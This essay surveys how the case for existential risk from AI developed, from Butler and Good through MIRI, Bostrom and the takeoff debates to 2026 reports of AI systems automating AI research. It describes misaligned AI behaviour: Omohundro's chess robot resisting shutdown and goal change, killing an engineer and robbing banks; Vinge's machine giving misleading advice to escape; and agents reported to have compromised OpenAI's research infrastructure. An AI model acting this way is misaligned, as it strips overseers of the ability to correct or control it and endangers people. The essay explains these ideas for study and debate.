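# How the case for existential risk from AI formed, and how expected routes to AGI changed it

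## Who first argued that AI could end humanity, and what they meant

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. Writers have raised some version of the idea since 1863, but it became a detailed argument only between the 1990s and 2014, mostly through a small group of people who met on internet mailing lists. Most of them expected programmers to write a program that would then improve its own code. The companies that lead the field today instead trained their systems on enormous quantities of human text, and then further with rewards.

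### Basic terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal harm that the owner can endure, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, and a genocide is terminal for a whole people. An existential risk is both global and terminal. It would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A global catastrophe doesn't qualify if humanity could eventually recover from it, so Bostrom excluded even a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years. The definition also covers outcomes without extinction, including a future in which people live on but can never develop further, and one in which a successor civilisation gradually loses everything that people value.

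Most harms from AI fall well short of this. If a bank uses a biased model to judge loan applications and wrongly turns down thousands of people, this harms them, but a court or regulator can find the fault and make the bank correct it. In Bostrom's own example from 2002, people ask a machine of enormous intelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked and leaving nobody to correct the mistake. Bostrom placed this "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a rough and tentative ranking, by probability, of the ways intelligent life could suddenly end. The first three were the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (in this case, microscopic robots that copy themselves), nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living.

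Bostrom also judged risk by what people know at the time. The first atomic bomb test counts as an existential risk in this sense because some of the people involved feared it would ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have. An early writer could therefore have been right to call AI an existential risk in 2002 even if nobody ever builds the machine that writer feared.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. Neither definition specifies how to build such a system, and Bostrom left that open on purpose.

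Here, a system has a goal if its behaviour works towards a particular outcome. A chess program has the goal of winning whether or not it feels or wants anything. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend, and those intentions can differ. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden and colleagues (2023), defines alignment relative to a particular person, institution or humanity as a whole, so a machine that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with the tyrant.

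Developers make current systems using pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The model repeatedly tries to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, a person or a program scores the results, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely.

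### The forerunners, 1863 to 1965

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, sent a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. In the letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler applied the new theory of evolution to engines and clocks, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He expected them to keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, because machines would need human hands to build and mend them. Butler was therefore not predicting extinction, but the permanent domestication of humanity would still count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The letter is partly a joke (Butler looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), though it ends with a call to destroy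 every machine.

In a chapter of the novelist George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator wonders whether machines might come to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They could then do all the world's work without consciousness, and without the noisy human race. The narrator's friend Trost objects that machines are only extensions of the human body and stop when people stop. This is Butler's reassurance that machines depend on people, and the narrator answers that each improvement in the machines weakens it.

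*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human being but one. Scientists working with computers took up the subject around 1950. The mathematician Alan Turing discussed it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (about 1951), a talk he gave on a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He thought that once machines could think at all, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

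Turing spoke of control, but the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him on breaking German codes during the war, spoke of extinction. In the IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) said that machines able to design better machines might bring either a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race". Good added that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. This is an early case, perhaps the first, of a scientist describing extinction by AI as a real-world possibility and identifying the machines' aims as the thing to get right.

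Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised a similar worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). His example was a checkers program built by IBM. The program looked back over past games and adjusted the weight it gave each feature of a position, based on which weights were associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener worried about such machines because of their speed, not because he thought they were cleverer than people. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing, so its owners learn of a mistake too late to stop it.

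Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also warned that a machine trained on war games could win on points while sacrificing the nation, if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country really wanted. He concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly desire.

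*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) then gave the idea of machines designing better machines its best-known form. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1970 Good called for an association to consider the consequences and hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980, but nobody had founded the association by then.

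### From a mailing list to the AI companies

The discussion Good had asked for began in 1991, on an email list run by the Extropians, a Californian group. They were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, and many were libertarians. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable archive, opened with about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 people over roughly eight years. It has since grown to 256,000 messages from 20 years. The messages discuss subjects ranging from cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) to AI.

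Three subscribers matter most here. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, joined when the list opened. Bostrom joined in 1995, as a student. Eliezer Yudkowsky became a regular contributor in the mid-1990s, as a teenager. In 1998 Hanson invited Yudkowsky and 33 others to comment on an essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. Yudkowsky thought that another commentator, the Extropian philosopher Max More, had underestimated how unlike a human an AI would be, and he began a long paper on how to design an AI.

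By 2000 that paper had grown into Yudkowsky's first full account of a self-improving and "friendly" machine. In July of that year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with support from people he had met at a gathering of nanotechnology enthusiasts two months earlier. Its founders meant to build a superintelligence safely. Members of SL4, a second mailing list, for discussing the most extreme technological futures, shared that ambition. *Positive visions for AI*, by Rudolf and Florence, traces the AI safety movement to Yudkowsky and others on SL4, who discussed an intelligence explosion and the colonisation of the universe and were aiming for both. The people who became the best-known pessimists about AI were therefore trying at first to hasten it. The institute later gave up that aim and worked on the dangers of advanced AI instead, though Burden and colleagues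 could not establish exactly when.

Bostrom took an academic route. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they hoped would be more respectable than the Extropian list. In 2005 he became the first director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which gave the subject a place at a university until it closed in 2024. He had already agreed to advise the Singularity Institute, and the two institutes were in close touch. As late as March 2012 they were the only major research institutes that worked mainly on existential risk.

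These ideas reached a wider public through blogs. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, which opened in November 2006. Until 2009 Yudkowsky posted there almost daily, on probability, common errors of thought, ethics and AI. These essays became the founding texts of *LessWrong*, a group blog that opened in 2009. Yudkowsky wanted to train people to reason well in advance, because he believed that humanity might get only one attempt at superintelligence and could not learn by trial and error. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in February 2006. The institute also introduced its ideas to investors and technologists through its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

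Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the group's arguments into a single case. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Burden and colleagues say a new era began with its publication, with more money, more researchers and far more experimental work.

By then DeepMind, the first of the companies that would build the new systems, already existed. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, with Thiel among the early investors, and Google bought it in 2014. Musk helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, and Thiel was among those who pledged money to it. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, restated several of the old worries as experiments that researchers could run on existing learning systems. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who both worked on the paper, left OpenAI with several colleagues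 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype, invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic and also paid for safety work; *Timeline of AI safety* lists him as the funder of a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2017. The people who spread the ideas about AI risk and the people who funded the companies therefore overlapped, but the companies did not build what the Singularity Institute had in mind.

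### The historical question

Which parts of the case for existential risk came from assumptions about how people would build AGI, and which did not depend on them?

Burden and colleagues summarize the case as it stood in 2014. AI ability would jump suddenly and produce a single goal-directed superintelligence that could dominate the world. Almost any goal would lead such a machine to catastrophe, so building one without great care would end in disaster. Some of this argument seems tied to a particular picture of the technology. A sudden jump is easy to imagine if the missing ingredient is a clever piece of code that rewrites itself, but harder if ability grows with the size of very expensive training runs, since slightly weaker systems would normally come first. Burden and colleagues judge that the case does not need the jump, because people could also lose control gradually, to many systems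 that improve step by step.

Wiener's warning did not rely on that picture. It requires a machine that acts faster than people can follow and a purpose that its makers have stated badly, and his main example was a program that learned from experience. I. J. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is closer to the systems of 2026 than most of what the Singularity Institute proposed 35 years later.

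A claim can also remain true when the reason its author gave for it turns out to be wrong. Someone in 2002 might have expected an AI to pursue a goal single-mindedly because programmers would write the goal into it. If programmers don't do that, training by reward might or might not still produce a system that behaves in much the same way. Assessing each idea therefore means finding out whether the kind of machine it assumed ever arrived and, if not, whether the machines that did arrive give some other reason to believe it.

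## Self-improving machines and the intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in ability as AI systems design better AI systems. Of all the ideas in the early case, it depended most on a guess about how people would build AGI, because after 2000 its best-known supporters pictured a single program rewriting its own code. The underlying argument is older and does not depend on AGI being built that way.

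### Good's argument and Vinge's singularity

In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so if people could build the first such machine, it should be able to build a better one. The second machine would be a better designer still, and could build a third. Good concluded that human intelligence would end up far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it, a condition Burden and colleagues quote.

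Few people would deny that design is an intellectual activity. Good's definition is harder to meet, because the explosion starts only once a machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good thought that building such a machine would first require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, a forecast now listed on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions.

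The argument is weakest where it moves from one improvement to an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, the next designs one 2.5% better, and the gains keep halving. The improvements never stop, but no machine in the series is more than about 21% better than the first. To reach an explosion, the argument must also assume that the gains don't shrink too quickly.

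Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) popularized the name "singularity" for the intelligence explosion. Burden and colleagues trace the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who used it in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes too rapid to comprehend. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He adopted Good's reasoning and said more about the possible consequences, including the "physical extinction of the human race". He doubted that people could keep such a machine confined, because if it thought a million times faster than they did, it would in effect have years to devise advice that seemed helpful but would let it escape. He didn't expect a ban to work either, because it would only leave the advantage to someone else.

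The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it. Burden and colleagues think this judgment was reasonable at the time, because nobody had yet backed Vinge's idea with a formal theory or observations.

### Seed AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a mechanism for the intelligence explosion in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001). He described a seed AI, a hand-designed program that starts out weaker than a human and rewrites itself until it is superintelligent. Good's machine had to beat people at everything, but a seed AI only has to be good enough at programming to improve itself. It might write a version of its search routine that runs twice as fast, install it, and use the time it saves to improve the next routine. People can't rewrite their own brains this way, so a neuroscientist who discovers how memory works doesn't remember any better afterwards.

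Yudkowsky thought the climb to superintelligence might take weeks or even hours. A program can run a new version of itself as soon as it has written one, whereas a better engine has to be built in a factory. Electronic components also switch millions of times faster than nerve cells fire. In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he pointed out that a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and a thousand years' thinking in under nine hours. If it needed more hardware, it might take over other computers through the internet.

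The same chapter compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to about 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every couple of minutes. If the number had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. Physicists had needed years to reach that point, but nobody could have predicted the reaction's speed from the pace of their research. Yudkowsky argued that decades of slow progress in AI were likewise no evidence that a working seed AI would improve slowly. According to Burden and colleagues, he treated it as the default outcome that the first such machine would have nearly absolute physical power over the world. Bostrom later called this kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage.

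All this assumes that the machine's ability lies in code it can read and improve. It also assumes that better thinking is all the machine needs to make the next improvement.

### The growth equation

A simple equation makes the disagreement easier to see:

dI/dt = kI^r

Here I is how good AI systems are at improving AI, t is time, and dI/dt is the speed at which I grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r describes how much extra ability speeds up further improvement. If ability doubles, the speed of improvement is multiplied by 2^r. With k = 1 and a starting ability of 1, the solution is I = e^t when r = 1, and I = [1 + (1 − r)t]^(1/(1 − r)) otherwise.

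| r | What doubling ability does to the speed of improvement | Ability at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 times as fast | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 times as fast | infinite, at exactly t = 10 |
| 2 | 4 times as fast | infinite since t = 1 |

When r is 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, about 0.69 units of time. When r is 2, the first doubling takes half a unit, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single unit. A real machine's ability would not become infinite, but its growth would keep speeding up until something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of energy, stopped it.

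A small disagreement about how useful a cleverer researcher is can lead to very different forecasts. Someone who puts r at 0.9 expects rapid growth, while someone who puts it at 1.1 expects an explosion.

The equation also leaves out everything that research needs besides intelligence. Suppose a round of AI research takes ten days, with nine spent thinking and writing code and one spent running an experiment on a cluster of chips. If AI systems cut the nine days to zero, each round still takes a day. Research becomes at most ten times faster, however intelligent the systems are, unless they also find a way to shorten the experiment. So someone could think r is high and still not expect an explosion.

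### One project or the whole economy

In November 2008 Robin Hanson asked the readers of *Overcoming Bias* to imagine a company called UberTool. Its staff would use their tools to make better tools, keep the best improvements to themselves, and emerge only when they could undercut most industries and "take over the world". Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The exchange that followed, mainly between Hanson and Yudkowsky, makes up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means a very fast takeoff.

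Hanson's main test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team built such tools, and in 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people had heard of them. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson didn't think the team had missed a crucial idea. He argued that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He therefore doubted that a small team of AIs could succeed where a brilliant team with a head start had failed.

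Hanson also drew on economic history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every thousand years or so among farmers, and every 15 years after industry arrived. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. He therefore expected rapid change, but he thought many firms would share in the growth by trading with each other and copying each other's work. Early life seems to have wiped out every rival form, but the first farmers and the first industrialists gained a much smaller advantage over their competitors, mainly, he thought, because information had begun to leak more easily.

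Yudkowsky thought farming set "too low a standard" for comparison and preferred the example of the human brain. It is a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, but humans have been to the Moon. He thought brains differed from Engelbart's team in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's engineers got better tools but kept the same brains, so the most important part of the loop never improved. Hanson wasn't persuaded that AIs would build on their own gains any faster than human teams with tools.

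Both argued from very few cases. Engelbart's team was a single example, and funding contributed substantially to its failure. The human brain shows that a modest change in design can have large effects, but brains don't redesign themselves, and evolution took millions of years to make the change. Hanson has so far been closer to the truth about whether a single project would get far ahead of the others. In 2026 at least three companies have AI systems that do a substantial part of their research.

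### Gradual takeoff and the sceptics

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report included at the end of the debate book. He asked what return to expect on "cognitive reinvestment", which means putting intellectual work into making better minds and getting more intellectual work back. This is close to asking for the value of r. He looked for clues in human evolution, the growth of computing power and the history of chess programs. The brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size over a few million years, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the returns on bigger brains had not diminished sharply.

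Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, disputed that evidence in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution selected apes for survival and reproduction rather than skill with technology, which came suddenly, as a by-product, once other pressures had produced a suitable brain. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano therefore expected that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already extremely useful. He also gave a checkable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

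Output has recently taken more than 20 years to double, so a slow takeoff in this sense would still be the fastest growth in history. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, suggested another measure in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026). Takeoff speed is usually defined as the time from AGI to superintelligence, but people use both terms loosely. Cotra proposed asking how much progress fields such as batteries and robotics would make in a calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work, measured in years of progress at the old human pace. She suspected that many people who expect AGI soon but aren't very worried assume this number will stay low.

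The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argued that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Sustaining Moore's law, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A bottleneck in one part of the process may hold up the rest, and physical limits will eventually slow the growth of hardware. Even exponential growth in hardware has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess.

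When ideas become harder to find, r falls, but not necessarily below one. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, but each doubling of AI ability makes new ideas harder to find, so that the same workforce progresses only 0.7 times as fast. If the AI systems are themselves the researchers, doubling their ability also doubles the workforce, so progress becomes 1.4 times as fast overall. This is the r = 0.5 case, in which growth continues but never explodes. If the difficulty of finding ideas rose more slowly, r would be closer to one. It could pass one if AI systems became better researchers as well as more numerous. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, argued from past gains in software efficiency that r may well be above one for AI research, though they considered the estimate very uncertain.

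The chess comparison depends on the scale. A chess rating rises by the same number of points each time a player's odds against a fixed opponent multiply by the same factor, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one measure to the other. The value of r also depends on how people measure intelligence. Physical limits matter only if they apply near the human level, which would be odd, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is the hardest to answer by argument alone, because it depends on how AI research is done.

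### AI systems doing AI research

There is now some evidence on that, but it concerns a different process from the one Yudkowsky described in 2001. The program that runs a language model is fairly short, and most of the model's ability lies in billions of numbers set by training. A model that rewrote the program might make itself run faster, but it could not read through the numbers and correct them as a programmer would correct code. To get a much better model, developers usually have to train again, which takes large numbers of chips and often weeks or months. The process that has emerged is automated research, in which many copies of existing models write code, run experiments and check results for the next model, while people direct the work. This is a form of the loop Good described, but each round depends on data centres and a company's staff.

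OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps. People still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate, and computing power may also limit progress more as other obstacles are removed.

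In a November sequel, *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported that agents had completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Their success varied considerably by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for complex code of the kind that runs finished models. The overall success rate doubled quickly, in seven months, but research itself didn't necessarily speed up by the same amount. If agents did half of all research work instantly, and people did the other half at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast.

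Google DeepMind has given two different impressions of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though some parts of the work were becoming automated. In late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the recent Gemini models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains this as AI systems helping to design and debug their successors and to generate their training data. Kavukcuoglu didn't claim that the process runs without people. The statements may be compatible, since AI can help a great deal with many steps while the slowest steps still set the overall pace. The October finding is better evidence because it comes from a formal risk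 assessment.

The strongest evidence for a real speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered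 most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

A single doubling of speed is little evidence about r. If agents made researchers twice as productive and then stopped getting better at research, progress would stay at double speed and there would be no explosion. If the acceleration compounded instead, a naive extrapolation in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gave superintelligence within a year. The dispute is over whether it will compound. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than agents' help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as before.

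Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and technology forecaster, thinks benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities because they favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he compared a benchmark-based estimate with data from inside AI companies. According to the estimate, the best models in September could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The figure from OpenAI's own research work was about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. This gap weakens forecasts that simply extend the benchmark trend, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data.

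People who know this evidence well still disagree, though less than Hanson and Yudkowsky did. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation in which Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause.

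A company can interrupt automated research, unlike the hypothetical seed AI that would improve itself in an afternoon. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, which showed early signs of critical hacking ability. The computing power used for these training experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% the following week, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

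## The ideal rational agent as a model of future AI

An intelligence explosion would make a machine powerful, but what the machine would do with that power is a separate question. Nobody could examine a superintelligence in 2000, so early writers borrowed a model from economics. They treated future AI as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the act with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities.

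### Where the model came from

In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated the appeal of the rational agent model with Israel's Iron Dome missile defence system, which uses two $50,000 interceptors for each rocket it shoots down. He pointed out that many of the rockets are cheap and inaccurate, so it makes no sense to fire at all of them. Suppose a rocket has a 1% chance of doing $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $20,000, less than the $100,000 cost of intercepting it, so the system should let it fall. If the chance is 20%, the expected harm is $400,000 and the system should fire. Omohundro argued that the designers of any important system would want it to make such trade-offs consistently, and economists had shown that consistent trade-offs amount to maximising expected utility.

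AI researchers had already adopted the same standard. The leading textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), presents the field as the design of rational agents, which act to get the best expected outcome.

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the idea its most complete mathematical form, a theoretical agent called AIXI. His paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* combined decision theory with a general method of prediction devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives shorter programs more weight, doubling the weight for each bit fewer. It then uses all the weighted programs to predict the results of its possible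 actions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Hutter argued that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI, but no computer can run it. Even a cut-down version, limited to t units of time and memory, needs on the order of t × 2^t steps. If t is 100, that is about 10^32 steps. AIXI was still influential as a definition. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) mentions that a measure of intelligence based on AIXI won an award from the Singularity Institute. Hutter had developed the measure with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

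The most precise account of general intelligence at the time described a maximiser, and no working general system existed to compare it with. The forum essay *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* treats this as a weakness in the early case for existential risk. Its author thinks many high estimates of the risk date from a time when people could barely imagine an AGI that wasn't a maximiser.

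### The four axioms and the money pump

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the economic result behind this model in the 1940s. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, which are options that give each outcome a known probability. Their four conditions, or axioms, appear here roughly as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

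| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one of them or finds them equally good |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | If B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of A, and otherwise C |

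Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For example, a traveller might like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Cardiff can be given a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The traveller does not need to calculate anything or know that these numbers exist.

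The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that agents who don't can lose money for nothing, in what philosophers call a money pump. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose this person starts in Memphis and pays $100 for each move to a preferred city. They go to Chicago, then to New York, and then back to Memphis, where they are $300 poorer and have the same reason to leave again.

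Money pumps are a good argument for transitivity, but people break other axioms without seeming foolish. In a famous example by the French economist Maurice Allais, many people choose a certain $2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second means that it is smaller, so no assignment of utilities fits both choices.

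Omohundro thought an advanced AI would not stay inconsistent for long. This part of his argument relied on seed AI, a self-improving AI that could look through its own design and remove weaknesses in advance, whereas markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that a competitor has found.

### What a chess robot would do

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro used the model to argue that AI systems with harmless goals could still be dangerous. His main example, which he developed further in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), was a robot whose utility depends only on winning games of chess.

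Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games a year for ten years, but there is a 30% chance that an engineer will unplug it after the first year. If it does nothing, it can expect 0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 7,300 wins. If it spends a month making itself impossible to unplug, it loses about 83 wins and can expect 9,917, so it spends the month. An unplugged robot wins no games, and that is reason enough to do this without any fear of death. Its utility function also gives no weight to the engineer's life, so it would kill the engineer if that were the easiest reliable way to stay on.

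The other drives follow in the same way. If someone tries to make the robot value checkers too, it will resist, because a robot that divides its time wins fewer chess games. It has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy processors and chess tutors. It has a reason to write a faster search routine too, because it does the work once and benefits in every later game. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and said that a system would act on them unless something in its design explicitly opposed them. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a robot that might delete part of its utility function to save memory, or one that might adopt a desire for revenge even when revenge would set back its other goals, and advertise it to deter attackers.

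In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the idea more cautiously as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The means he listed were survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have good reasons to do something without one, as most people do when they file a tax return.

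Bostrom also described conditions that would weaken these reasons. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and software that can copy itself may not care whether any particular copy survives. The reason to gather resources is strongest for a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand easily. Under those conditions, even a modest goal might not limit what it acquires. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to recheck its count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would have no reason to stop if checking used up nothing it cared about.

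A real chess program does none of this. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, argues that such a program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions it searches. Stopping an engineer isn't a legal move, so extra computing power will never lead the program to consider it. This is true of chess programs, but Omohundro's robot needs much more, including a model of the physical world that contains itself and the engineer, and a way to act on that world. An AI agent that can operate a computer and read its developer's emails already has much of this.

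### MIRI's mathematics of ideal agents

MIRI's researchers started with the theory of ideal agents and looked for places where it broke down. Their 2014 research agenda, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, was about problems they expected any very capable agent to raise, whatever its design.

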